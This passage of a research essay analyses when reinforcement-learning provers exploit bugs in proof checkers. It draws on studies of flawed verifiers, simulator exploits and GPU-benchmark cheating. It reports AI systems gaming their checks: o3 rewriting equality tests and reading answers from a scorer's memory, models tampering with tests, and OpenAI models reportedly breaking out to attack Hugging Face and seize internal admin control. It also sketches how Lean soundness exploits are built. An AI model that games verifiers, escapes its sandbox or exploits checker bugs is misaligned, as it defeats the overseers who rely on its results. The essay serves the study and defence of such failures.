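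But the result assumes that errors are random. Every wrong answer has the same fixed chance of acceptance, so a model cannot learn to write wrong answers that are more likely to pass. With a soundness bug, the kernel accepts the same bad file every time, and a model can learn to write that file.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of error directly. It trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on long sums of decimal numbers. With a correct verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. When the verifier accepted a random 20% of wrong answers, the models learned more slowly but ended up at a similar level. In other runs, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began opening its answers with it, kept doing mostly sound arithmetic and stopped improving too early.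 When the word was "python", the model learned to write imitation code followed by an invented output, and its accuracy fell to almost nothing. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", against 85.6% with a correct verifier.

To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage as the average true score of the answers that contain it, relative to other attempts at the same problem. They repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers. Common triggers led to collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a positive advantage still spread, because the model picked them up along with correct behavior, while those with a negative advantage faded away and did no harm.

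That last result is evidence against the simple account of training, in which every rewarded trick becomes more common. A file that exploits a kernel bug contains no valid proof. On problems that the model often solves, such a file has about the lowest conditional advantage possible, so a rare exploit should become rarer. But if the model never finds a valid proof for a problem, all its attempts equally fail the true standard, so the conditional advantage is zero and nothing makes the exploit less common.

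Egashira and colleagues picked phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the base model's answers, so "rare" is a loose description here. Even a 5% phrase is 50,000 times as common as a trick that appears one time in a million.

After comparing such experiments, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from a verifier's error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the model can find and reproduce it. In one of the studies they cover, the verifier was a language model that could be led to approve empty phrases, and 94% of the trained model's outputs were the words "Thought Process:". In another, the verifier was a set of incomplete tests for Python programs. The tests accepted some wrong programs, but over 800 updates the model never learned to produce more of them.

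In a third study from their review, six models first trained on example solutions, 1.2% of which cheated by tampering with the tests. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 updates of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Two of eight models that had not seen the examples also learned to cheat, but their true performance only stalled. A trick's starting share can therefore come from training data as well as from the model's own random experiments.

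The review is limited because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from Alibaba's Qwen family, and few trained a model above 32 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi see the lack of a theory of exploitable errors as the largest gap in the field. They point out that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

### When does the false share grow?

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, supply part of such a theory. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind of training discussed here.) They divide a model's answers into correct ones, rejected ones and "hacks", which the verifier accepts although they are wrong. Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are hacks. In our notation, q is b/(v + b). They show that the log-odds of q change at the rate

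p(1 − p) · [ L + q · ‖s_H − s_G‖² ].

Here s_H and s_G are the directions in which to move the model's weights to make hacks and correct answers, respectively, more likely. The second term in the brackets, called hack bias, is never negative. It reflects that hacks contribute to the reward in proportion to their share. L, for "leakage", is positive if the change that favors correct answers over rejected ones also favors hacks over correct answers, and it can be negative.

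For a rare bug, q is tiny, so hack bias is negligible and whether hacks gain on correct answers depends entirely on leakage. If the model had a separate adjustable number for each of the three kinds of answer, hacks would gain only if q > 1/2, meaning they were already the majority of accepted answers. Otherwise, correct answers would crowd them out. Rad and colleagues describe a similar winner-take-all effect among rewarded behaviors.

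This is good news when a theorem has many valid proofs, unless leakage is positive. Leakage could be positive if, for example, calling a powerful automated tactic often turns failed proofs into successful ones, but the tactic has a flaw in how it reports gaps. As the model learns to call the tactic more often, it will also hit the flaw more often, even without searching for it.

The experiments by Moya and colleagues fit the theory, but in all of them hacks were already common at the start. In a simple simulated task, when hacks made up half of the accepted answers at the start, correctness fell throughout the recorded period. With a starting share of 30% it rose and then fell, and with 10% it rose. They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. The prompt contained a hint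 with the right ending but a wrong beginning, so the model could hack the verifier by copying it. Before using GRPO, they trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test problems, but only 2.2% of its answers were correct.

Moya and colleagues prove that the developers could not have detected the hacks from the training logs alone. The prompts, answers and verdicts have the same distribution whether the accepted answers are all correct or partly hacks, so no monitor that relies only on them can tell the two cases apart. No adjustment based only on them can guarantee fewer hacks without risking fewer correct answers. The remedy is information from outside the logs, such as an audit. Correctness reached 97.2% when training used an audit of every accepted answer to discourage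 hacks, and 95.2% when the audit covered a quarter of the accepted answers.

The impossibility result is less alarming for proofs than for most other tasks. It assumes that only an audit can reveal whether an accepted answer is correct, but an axiom report or a second checker can automatically provide some of that information for a Lean file.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tested which flaws in a verifier do damage. They trained models with about 4 billion parameters to explain the decisions of access-control rules, which allow or block an action depending on ten features of the situation. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can work out exactly which features were responsible for each decision. This program served as the exact verifier. The researchers degraded it in seven ways and trained models against each version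 for 150 updates.

One degraded verifier checked whether the features in an explanation were enough to settle the decision, but not whether all of them were relevant. The model began padding its explanations, and in one late example it cited eight features when three were enough. By the end of training, the flawed verifier gave the explanations an average score of 0.940, but their true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training against the exact verifier raised the true score to 0.871. Other flaws did much less harm. A verifier that used an outdated set of rules often gave the wrong score but still mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones, and training against it did no measurable harm.

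Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that optimistic verifiers, which score answers too highly, do more damage than pessimistic ones. When they repeated the work with other software and models, the effect went in the same direction but was smaller. Padding lowered the model's true score by 0.218 points in the original runs and by 0.017 to 0.096 in the repeats, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. Padding was also an easy exploit to find, since the model already cited five or six features before training.

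The asymmetry suggests that designers of proof checkers should prefer a kernel that rejects some valid proofs to one that accepts some invalid ones. Arunkumar and colleagues themselves assume, as Stroebl and colleagues did, that verifiers in mathematics are exact.

### Where the size of the trusted base comes in

So far we have assumed that a bug exists. A smaller trusted computing base matters because it may contain fewer bugs for a search to hit.

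Suppose the base has S lines of code and d bugs per line on average, scattered independently. A search of N attempts has at least a 63% chance of hitting any bug whose trigger probability is above 1/N. Call those bugs reachable, ignore the rest, and let F(N) be the reachable share of all bugs. (This F is a fraction, not the set of dangerous files from the previous section.) The expected number of reachable bugs is then d · S · F(N), and the chance that there are none is

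exp(−d · S · F(N)).

The table compares a trusted base of 100,000 lines with one of 5,000, assuming one bug per thousand lines, a round number chosen for illustration.

| Reachable share of bugs, F | No reachable bug in 100,000 lines | No reachable bug in 5,000 lines | Advantage of the small base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.905 | 0.995 | 0.09 |
| 0.03 | 0.050 | 0.861 | 0.81 |
| 1 | almost 0 | 0.007 | under 0.01 |

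The top row resembles the era of human authors. The large base has a hundred bugs and the small one has five, but hardly anyone can reach them, so the small base improves the odds by only nine percentage points. In the middle row, a search can reach 3% of the bugs. The large base now almost certainly has a reachable bug and the small base probably doesn't, so the added optimization pressure has made the small base more valuable. In the bottom row, the search can reach every bug, so both bases almost certainly have a reachable one and the small base loses its advantage.

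The middle row makes the argument look a little stronger than other values of F would, because the advantage peaks at almost exactly F = 0.03. Under these assumptions, however, the advantage will rise and then fall for any two bases of different sizes, with the peak in a different place.

The nearest evidence on how quickly F grows with the number of attempts comes from fuzzing, which tests a program by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a seven-day experiment in which the amount of code the inputs exercised grew roughly with the logarithm of the effort. If F behaved the same way, going from a million attempts to a trillion would only double it. *Fuzzing at Scale* (2024) notes that each further bug takes substantially more effort to find than the last. On this evidence, more attempts alone would move a checker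 from the top row toward the middle row very slowly.

A better searcher could change the odds of hitting a bug much faster. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the discovery of security flaws as a power law, in which the rate of discovery falls but has a long tail. In its scenarios, a fuzzer that alters inputs blindly stops finding flaws after a few months, while more creative approaches still find new ones after ten years. AI systems have already found several soundness bugs in Lean's kernel, according to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), which lists a kernel small enough for people to check as one of three remedies. But those systems were looking for bugs on purpose, and a model in training that is only trying to prove theorems may have a much lower F.

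The size S is also harder to determine than it looks, because it must include everything a submission can reach, and a submission can sometimes enlarge that set. Tactics that run compiled code, such as `native_decide`, add Lean's compiler to the trusted code, and *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that known bugs in native code generation have led to proofs of False. A 5,000-line kernel does not protect against these bugs if the pipeline allows the tactic. It also would not have stopped the false acceptances on PutnamBench, which were caused by a missing warning rather than a fault in the kernel.

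Finally, the bottom row of the table depends heavily on the assumption that both bases have the same density of bugs. When others on the Lean forum suggested that there would always be bugs, Rute questioned this because the exposed part could be a small amount of heavily inspected code. If inspection reduced the small base to one bug per 10,000 lines, it would contain half a bug on average. It would then have a 61% chance of containing none, in which case even a search that could reach everything would find no bug.

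The formula describes a checker that nobody fixes, but developers normally remove a bug once they learn of it. Under an exhaustive search, fixing five bugs takes a few weeks of unpleasant work, while fixing a hundred may take a few years, and each repair could introduce a new bug.

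## What do agents that exploited simulator bugs show about proof checkers?

Automated searches have often hit unnoticed bugs in computer games and physics simulators, so these cases are the natural precedents for a proof checker. They are good precedents only if a search could reach a checker's bugs in a similar way.

### Swimmers, aircraft and walls

In 1994 Karl Sims bred virtual creatures in a simulated physical world. A program scored each creature, copied the best ones with random changes, and repeated the process. When Sims tried to breed swimmers, some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very fast, which moved them through the water at unrealistic speeds. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 32 stories of surprising results from researchers, traces this trick to the Euler method, which the simulator used to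 advance time. The method calculates the forces at one instant and treats them as constant until the next.

That is accurate enough for slow movements, but for fast ones the errors can add energy from nowhere. If a body part swings like a weight on a spring, the simplest Euler method multiplies its energy at every step by

1 + (ωh)²,

where h is the length of the step and ω measures how fast the part swings. At ωh = 0.1 the part gains 1% per step, and at twice that speed it gains 4%. In this idealized case, a creature that twitches slightly faster than its siblings also gains slightly more energy, so selection can improve the exploit little by little.

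Some bugs took hardly any search to find. In 1997 Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design a controller for braking aircraft landing on a carrier, with a score that rewarded low stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but controllers with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. These controllers created a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the program recorded a perfectly gentle landing. Feldt suspected the simulator only after finding no bug in the evolutionary algorithm. In the video game NERO, robots learned to wiggle up vertical walls by exploiting a bug in the game engine that a few people already knew about.

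Lehman and colleagues picked their stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, and people don't submit anecdotes about searches that found no bug in the simulator. The stories therefore can't be used to estimate how often a search finds one.

### An unknown bug in Q*bert

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) give enough detail to estimate the amount of search. They trained neural networks to play Atari games, with the game's score as the reward. At each update, their algorithm made 798 randomly altered copies of the current network, played one game with each, and moved the network toward the 50 best.

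In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes. One network learned to finish the first level and then hop around, apparently at random. The cubes blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million, but the game did not advance to the second level. The previous record for such programs was about 24,000. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain why this happened. According to Lehman and colleagues, even the original developers of Q*bert, who had made a different version, did not know about the bug after decades of play.

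Each run used 400 processors for ten hours, enough for thousands of updates at most, or no more than a few million games. Only one of the three runs reached such scores, and the networks saved after the first two hours or so averaged 8,000 at best. Even the successful network did not trigger the bug reliably, since 22 of its 30 test games ended with a low score.

### Box surfing

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders earned a point if all of them were out of sight and lost a point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite score. A game lasted 240 steps, and nobody earned points during the first 40%, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

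In a hide-and-seek simulation, the hiders learned to build forts out of boxes, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps far away. Baker and colleagues expected no new strategies after that. But after 380 million games, or about 91 billion steps, the seekers began to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort. This worked because an agent could push itself along even when it was off the ground, and any box it was gripping moved with it. The designers had written that rule without seeing what it allowed. OpenAI, where the team worked, later said it had not known that the environment supported some of the agents' strategies.

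### Fake speedups in GPU programs

Language models have exploited flawed environments too. Some of the best-documented cases involve writing fast programs for GPUs (graphics chips). Programmers call these programs kernels, but they are unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on KernelBench, a set of 250 such tasks. The reward was a reference program's running time divided by that of the model's program, provided that the outputs matched.

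KernelBench timed only the GPU's main stream, the default queue for its work. The model learned to run work on extra streams, so the timer stopped before that work had finished. In the initial training, 82 of the 250 programs used this trick, and the reported overall speedup of 18 times was entirely artificial. Li and colleagues discovered the loophole only during training, and they believe that nobody can anticipate such problems. Outside users on GitHub found another loophole, in which the program returned an object that delayed the calculation until the correctness check, after the timer had stopped.

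In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran into KernelBench's flaws even though they didn't train the models that wrote the programs. Existing language models proposed eight programs at a time, and the researchers ran the four most promising on a GPU and fed the results back. The average speedup on 200 tasks was 3.13, but it fell to 1.49 when they excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws. Their company, Sakana AI, had already had to correct its claims for a similar system, the AI CUDA Engineer (2025). *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* quotes the company's admission that the system had found a memory exploit that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

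Such behavior is now common. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, flagged 14.5% of their agent's GPU submissions as reward hacking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 replaced the equality test so that the scoring program marked every answer correct. On another task, o3 searched the running scoring program's memory for the right answer and returned it.

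### Does a proof checker offer the same footholds?

Sims's swimmers could improve their exploit in small steps because extra speed always counted. A search for a file that exploits a soundness bug gets no such partial credit. The phantom-parameter bug in Lean's kernel took several steps to exploit, and a file that got all but one of them right would have scored zero, the same as a blank file. Suppose an exploit needs five unusual choices, each of which a model makes one time in a hundred. A search can find them one at a time in about 500 attempts if each correct choice raises the score, but it needs about ten billion attempts if only the complete set does.

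In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) draw a similar contrast between making a program faster, where every gain counts, and producing an acceptable proof, where the reward is all or nothing. They also trained models on KernelBench, but gave incorrect programs a score of zero, however close they were to working. Many needed only one small fix, and the zeros discouraged the model from writing them.

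An all-or-nothing test did not prevent reward hacking in early experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, which often copied the reference program it was supposed to replace. Baronio and colleagues think these copies were probably the only attempts that scored, so training reinforced them disproportionately. A yes-or-no verdict protects a proof checker only if a complete exploit is hard to produce.

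Developers can also put the slope back. In the final version of Kevin, the model saw the results of each attempt and revised its program over four turns. The reward for turn t was

r_t + 0.4 · r_(t+1) + 0.16 · r_(t+2) + …,

where r_t is the score of the program from that turn. A failed program that led to a success on the next turn therefore earned 40% of the later score. If developers trained a prover this way, a failed file would earn credit for leading to an exploit, and Lean's error messages would help the model work out what to change.

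Another difference is that a creature can push slightly harder and its movement will change slightly, whereas a Lean file with one wrong character often does not even parse. But GenProg, a program-repair tool that Lehman and colleagues describe, found exploits even though it worked with discrete text. It uses an evolutionary algorithm to alter code and favors versions that pass more tests. Given a faulty sorting program, it produced a version that always returned an empty list, which the tests counted as sorted. In another experiment, one program deleted the files that contained the correct answers, after which it and all its rivals got perfect scores. Both exploits were simple to write and took advantage of careless tests.

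Games also give an agent many chances to stumble on a bug, with 240 steps in hide-and-seek and up to 25,000 in Q*bert. A proof gets a single verdict, but the kernel checks every lemma in the file, so a proof with millions of lines also offers many chances. Most of them don't help the search, because a kernel bug on a step that was already valid leaves the verdict unchanged, whereas a simulated swimmer can benefit from a bug that gives it free energy at almost any moment.

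A simulator is slightly wrong almost everywhere because it approximates. The KernelBench tests had a similar weakness because they accepted small numerical differences. The model in Li and colleagues' experiment learned to save old results and return them for new inputs, and a few of these wrong answers were close enough to pass. A proof kernel has no such tolerance, because each step either follows the rules or doesn't. Its errors are isolated mistakes in the code, so a search can't find them through gradual improvement.

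### Which parts of a checking pipeline resemble a simulator?

These differences mostly protect the kernel. They do much less for the rest of the pipeline, as the table shows.

| Part of the pipeline | What it takes to reach a flaw | Most similar case |
|---|---|---|
| Script that reads the output | A file whose failure shows up where the script does not look | GPU work outside the timed stream |
| Tactics and error reporting | An ordinary tactic call in the right context | Controllers that overflowed the braking force |
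| Notation in the theorem statement | A line that redefines a symbol | o3's replacement of the equality test |
| Kernel | A term that the front end would not normally produce | The Q*bert bug, at most |

The comparison with proof checking is closest for the scripts that run the checker. KernelBench's timer measured only one stream and missed work done in the others, just as a script can miss a warning about `sorry`. The flaw that caused the false acceptances on PutnamBench was also easy to trigger, since it took only an ordinary tactic call.

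It also matters whether a submission can access the program that checks it. o3 could read the right answer from the scorer's memory because its code ran in the same process. A Lean file can likewise run its own programs while Lean is checking it, and comparator is meant to remove that danger. An agent that can only submit a finished proof term has to find a flaw in the kernel or in the code that reads the term.

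Q*bert is the most worrying precedent for kernels because its bug survived for decades in a widely used Atari program of only a few kilobytes. But players had no reason to audit the code, and the game had no precise specification to compare it with. A proof kernel must follow a short list of logical rules, and experts do look for places where it departs from them. Collecting ordinary points also led the Q*bert agent to the end of the first level, where the bug was, whereas ordinary proofs do not lead a prover toward malformed data types.

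### What language models already know

Language models do not have to stumble on a bug, because they can read code and understand how a scoring system works. METR contrasts them with an earlier agent that learned to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. That agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented, so it could not have known that it was cheating. When METR showed o3 one of the model's own plans for cheating and asked whether the plan fitted the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten.

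Knowledge can replace a lot of blind search. The seekers needed 380 million games to discover box surfing, whereas o3 eventually cheated in every attempt METR generated on one task from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on METR's other main set of tasks, possibly because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, though METR notes that the tasks may also have been harder.

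METR interprets these attempts as a habit of cheating that o3 learned during training and carried over to new tasks. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) supports this interpretation. It compares two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and finds that R1-Zero, which had more reinforcement learning, cheated much more often on identical tasks. A model could therefore start its training as a prover already inclined to cheat because of what it learned elsewhere.

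A model could also start with useful information about its target, since Lean's source code and Rocq's list of old soundness bugs are both public. The calculation with five unusual choices treated each choice as independent and random, but a model that understands a bug would make all five together. This is the best reason to doubt that an all-or-nothing verdict will keep kernels safe.

Still, most of the flaws that language models have exploited were much easier to find than a bug in a proof checker's kernel. KernelBench's timer is four lines of Python, and anyone who knows how GPU streams work can see the problem. An unknown soundness bug is one that the kernel's developers have missed, and a publicly listed bug is useful only against a version that still contains it. More capable models may be better at finding new bugs, but it is less clear that they will cheat more often. *The State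 of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) compares several studies and finds that they disagree about whether reward hacking increases with capability.

Rogero also describes agents that look for another way when developers block their first attempt. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests. For more than two months before that, they had exploited one of OpenAI's internal systems, first to pass messages and later to gain administrator control. A proving agent that behaves like this and cannot prove its theorem will probably attack the script, the sandbox or the file that records the verdict before it looks for a mistake in the kernel.

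## How rare are the inputs that trigger a checker bug, and does rarity protect?

A model can arrive at a kernel exploit in three ways. In accidental discovery, the model is only trying to prove a theorem and writes a file that happens to trigger a bug. In reasoned discovery, it remembers or works out how to fool the checker without being asked. In instructed discovery, somebody tells it to break the checker. Rare triggers protect a kernel well against accidental discovery, much less against reasoned discovery, and hardly at all against instructed discovery. Evidence about one kind of discovery is often poor evidence about the others.

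### Hitting a bug by accident

Rarity might protect because training can reinforce only what a model has already written, and a prover mostly writes files that resemble the proofs it has seen. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that reinforcement learning of this kind mostly changes how often a model produces outputs it could already produce.

Most known triggers in Lean are nothing like ordinary proofs. One bug required a structure with 2^32 (about four billion) fields. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes another, in which the 32-bit count of references to an object could overflow and corrupt memory. Exploiting it required billions of references to a single object and a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory.

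The release notes in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) list five soundness bugs. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), four of them can be reached only through metaprogramming, which means running a program while Lean is still processing the file. The fifth also needs a malicious metaprogram, which must run in the same process as the kernel, as The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains.

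A false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem illustrates how many odd steps it can take to trigger a checker bug. In *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, Hanson (2026) forced Lean to treat −4,294,967,296 as a natural number. Hanson attached this malformed number to a constant, then started a metaprogram in the middle of the file that passed the kernel a new declaration containing the number. Finally, Hanson had the kernel compare the number with 2^63 − 1. The kernel's fast arithmetic evaluated both "greater than" and "less than or equal to" as false, a contradiction from which Fermat's Last Theorem follows immediately.

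Count this as five unlikely choices. In general, suppose that a trigger needs k unlikely choices and that a model makes each one with probability q, independently of the others. One attempt then hits the bug with probability q^k. With n attempts per training step, the average wait for the first hit is

1 / (n · q^k) steps.

If n = 8,192 and q = 0.001, a trigger that needs two choices turns up after about 120 steps on average, and one that needs five turns up after about 1.2 × 10^11 steps. At one step per minute, the first takes about two hours and the second roughly 230,000 years.

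| Chance of each choice, q | Steps to first hit, k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | under 1 | under 1 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 120 | 1.2 million |
| 0.001 | 120 | 120,000 | 120 billion |

Training volume keeps growing, but growth alone is a slow way to reach the bottom right corner of the table. At q = 0.001, each additional unlikely choice in a trigger multiplies the number of attempts needed by a thousand. To see the five-choice trigger within 10,000 steps, a developer would need 12 million times as many attempts per step. Even if training volume grew tenfold every year, reaching that number would take about seven years.

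One hit is also not enough for a model to learn an exploit. Lyu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems and used other language models as judges. Such judges sometimes accept junk answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". Before training, the researchers measured what they call the exposure of each kind of junk:

exposure = attempts per step × share of attempts that contain the junk × share of those that the judge accepts.

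Some kind of junk answer took over in 12 of the main runs, and the first kind to take over was always the one with the highest exposure, meaning the most accepted answers per step. The kind with the highest acceptance rate came first in only six of those runs. The lowest exposure that led to a takeover was 1.92 accepted junk answers per step, out of 256 attempts. By the time junk took over, the model had typically collected several hundred rewards for it.

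Without intervention, the model stayed far below that level. Of 174,760 answers that Lyu and colleagues sampled before training, only 19 fell into any of their 14 categories of junk. Even a judge that accepted all 19 would give an exposure below 0.03. In three control runs, the model did not exploit the judges within 300 steps. It did so in the other runs only after the researchers planted junk answers in the data for an earlier round of training.

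The control runs are the best experimental evidence that rarity protects. Junk of all kinds together appeared about once in 9,000 answers, a hundred times as often as our two-choice trigger, and still no exploitation followed. But the evidence comes from one small model, short runs and judges that are nothing like a proof kernel. Among the runs with planted junk, 12 of the 21 on hard problems ended in exploitation and none of the 12 on easy problems did, because an accepted exploit stands out more when few other answers pass. A lab that trains a prover on very hard theorems should therefore expect less protection from rarity than the control runs suggest.

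Triggering a bug by accident also often doesn't help the model. Coq's list of critical bugs includes one, still open when the developers published the list, that corrupts memory when Coq evaluates certain malformed terms. The developers think a user could trigger it by chance, but that it would almost always cause a crash unless someone was deliberately exploiting it. The pipeline would reject a file that crashed the checker, and training would not reinforce it.

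### Triggers made from ordinary parts

The reassuring figures all depend on q being small. A trigger that combines five ordinary language features, each with q = 0.1, appears after 12 steps.

A recent bug in Rocq's kernel comes close to this. Rocq accepts a recursive function only if it can verify that the function will eventually stop, because one that runs forever can be used to prove anything. VulnCheck's *rocq prover before guard checker accepts non terminating fixpoint* describes how part of this test checked only a function's calls to itself. A group of functions that called one another, but never themselves, could therefore pass the test and run forever. One can use such a group to construct a number that equals its own successor, and from that a proof of False. The proof needs no axioms, plugins or unsafe settings, and Rocq's axiom report shows no problem.

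Programmers often write functions that call one another, but to trigger this bug the functions must also sit inside another recursive function and pass along an argument that grows. The file must then use the faulty definition to close the goal, or it earns nothing. So 12 steps is surely too pessimistic for this bug, but a prover that writes ordinary recursive definitions starts much closer to it than to Hanson's malformed number.

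The pipeline's settings can also reduce the number of unusual choices needed to trigger a bug. In the same forum thread, Hanson gave a much simpler exploit that works if the pipeline allows `native_decide`, the tactic that trusts compiled code. Lean lets an author define a constant one way in the logic and supply different code for the compiler to run. Hanson defined a constant as true, told the compiler to use false, and proved that it was both. This takes about two unusual choices instead of five, which on the figures above cuts the time from 230,000 years to a couple of hours. The axiom report exposes such proofs only if somebody runs it.

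Rarity does not protect a badly written verifier, because the inputs that trigger its bugs are common. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) built deliberately flawed checkers for simple tasks and searched a fixed pool of answers for exploits. The flawed arithmetic checker accepted the first number it found anywhere in the answer. It passed 83% of the wrong answers in one test, and the search found an exploit within two queries in 94 of 100 trials. With a stricter checker, the search never found one. A Lean kernel is much closer to the stricter checker, but a hastily written script around it may not be.

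Training can also make an unlikely choice much more likely without ever rewarding an exploit. Suppose writing metaprograms helps a model with honest proofs, so training raises the probability of three of the five choices from 0.001 to 0.1 each. The expected wait would fall from 120 billion steps to about 120,000. That is still long for one training run, but the trigger probability measured before training would be a million times too low by the end.

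After a first hit, an exploit can spread from one problem to others. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with deliberate loopholes. In one set of problems, the model could see a few example tests and pass them without solving the general task. Programs that were merely wrong but passed the examples were fairly common at first. Programs with the expected answers written directly into them were much rarer, but they came to dominate training. One of these returned memorized answers in three cases, including 580,986 for a particular pair of inputs, and 0 for everything else.

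Hard-coding may have prevailed because it is a general method. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to their runs to estimate how much rewarding a hack on one problem encourages hacks on others. The problems with the largest estimated effect produced shortcuts like hard-coding. They also found that a model with a higher initial rate of hacking sometimes took longer to reach the point where half its attempts were hacks. More attempts per problem could make a model reach that point sooner.

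A proof of False would be an even more general method than hard-coding, so it would probably spread at least as well. But it can spread only after somebody has hit the bug, so spreading doesn't shorten the wait for a five-choice trigger that the model is unlikely ever to write.

### A model that thinks about the checker

Hanson reports finding the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem partly by thinking about easier exploits of the same kind that used `native_decide`. The five choices involved were not random, because once someone thinks of getting a malformed number into the kernel, the remaining steps follow fairly naturally.

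The same would be true of a model that reasons. Suppose it considers attacking the kernel in only one attempt in a thousand, but then gets each of the four remaining choices right half the time. The chance of a complete exploit is

0.001 × 0.5^4 = 1/16,000,

and with 8,192 attempts per step the first one arrives after about two steps. The file is as strange as before, so its rarity among human proofs is unchanged. What matters now is how often the model has the idea and how well it can carry it out.

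The 50% figure may be about right for a bug that the model has read about, but the model would first have to find an unknown bug, and the probability of each later step might be tiny. Nobody has measured either probability during the training of a prover.

Information about old bugs can reach a model. De Moura discusses a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture that combined a bug in Lean's kernel with an unrelated bug in a separate checker. Someone had reported the second bug shortly before. Ramana Kumar, who published the disproof, thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report.

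Training examples can also affect which exploit a model uses. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment mentioned earlier, in which 1.2% of the example solutions cheated. The model had to combine given numbers into a target number, and it could edit both the problem file and the test file. A 3-billion-parameter model trained without the examples learned to change the target to one it could reach. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the examples, some of which tampered with the test, almost always rewrote the test so that it would pass.

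Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the model learned a particular way of cheating from the examples, as well as a tendency to cheat. The two models differ in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the examples. A model also learns more directly from imitating worked examples than from reading a bug report among billions of other documents. The experiment shows how training data can make an exploit more likely, but it doesn't show a model working out a new one.

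In December 2026, Breitner wrote in *Riemann con leche* that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. He had seen "only publicity stunts" in which someone made an agent look sneaky. Breitner works on Lean, has written a checker for it and reviewed the fix for the phantom-parameter bug, so he is well placed to hear about such attempts. His observation is evidence against both accidental and reasoned discovery, and it deserves some weight because models were by then very good at finding kernel bugs.

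One reason not to give it too much weight is that companies do most of the relevant training in private. Max, who took the pessimistic side of the bet in *Can You Hear the Shape of a Lean Soundness Bug?*, points out that it is unclear whether OpenAI deliberately looked for all the soundness bugs it reported or discovered some through reward hacking. Max offers no evidence that reward hacking exposed any of them, but an outsider could not easily tell.

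The other is that an agent has little reason to look for a kernel bug while easier cheats still work. The DeepSeek prover that Vamshi and Yang tested got false proofs accepted through a missing warning in the front end. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) lists nine kinds of cheating by another trained prover, which its developers caught by comparing each proof's source with the original problem. Both provers cheated without being asked to. If developers block the easier cheats and keep rewarding acceptance, agents may have more reason to look for kernel bugs. Breitner's observation covers a period when many of the easier cheats still worked.

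### Search on instruction

The evidence is different when somebody asks for an exploit. Reacting to the Collatz case, de Moura said that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels" (quoted in Openwall, 2026). He was talking about what AI systems can do, so his remark is compatible with Breitner's observation about what they have tried unprompted.

One of the bugs that OpenAI reported shows why rarity gives little protection. Lean's kernel often has to decide whether two expressions are equal by definition, and it can fail to recognize some true equalities. It also stored earlier answers and combined them. According to The Lean Language Reference, the kernel could therefore reject an equality when it compared two expressions directly, yet accept it after comparing each of them with a third. An exploit had to arrange the comparisons in the right order and build a data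 type whose rules then contradicted each other. After a researcher using OpenAI's internal models reported the problem, an OpenAI agent produced two different exploits.

A prover would be very unlikely to produce that sequence by accident, but an agent that reads the kernel's source code could work it out from the bug.

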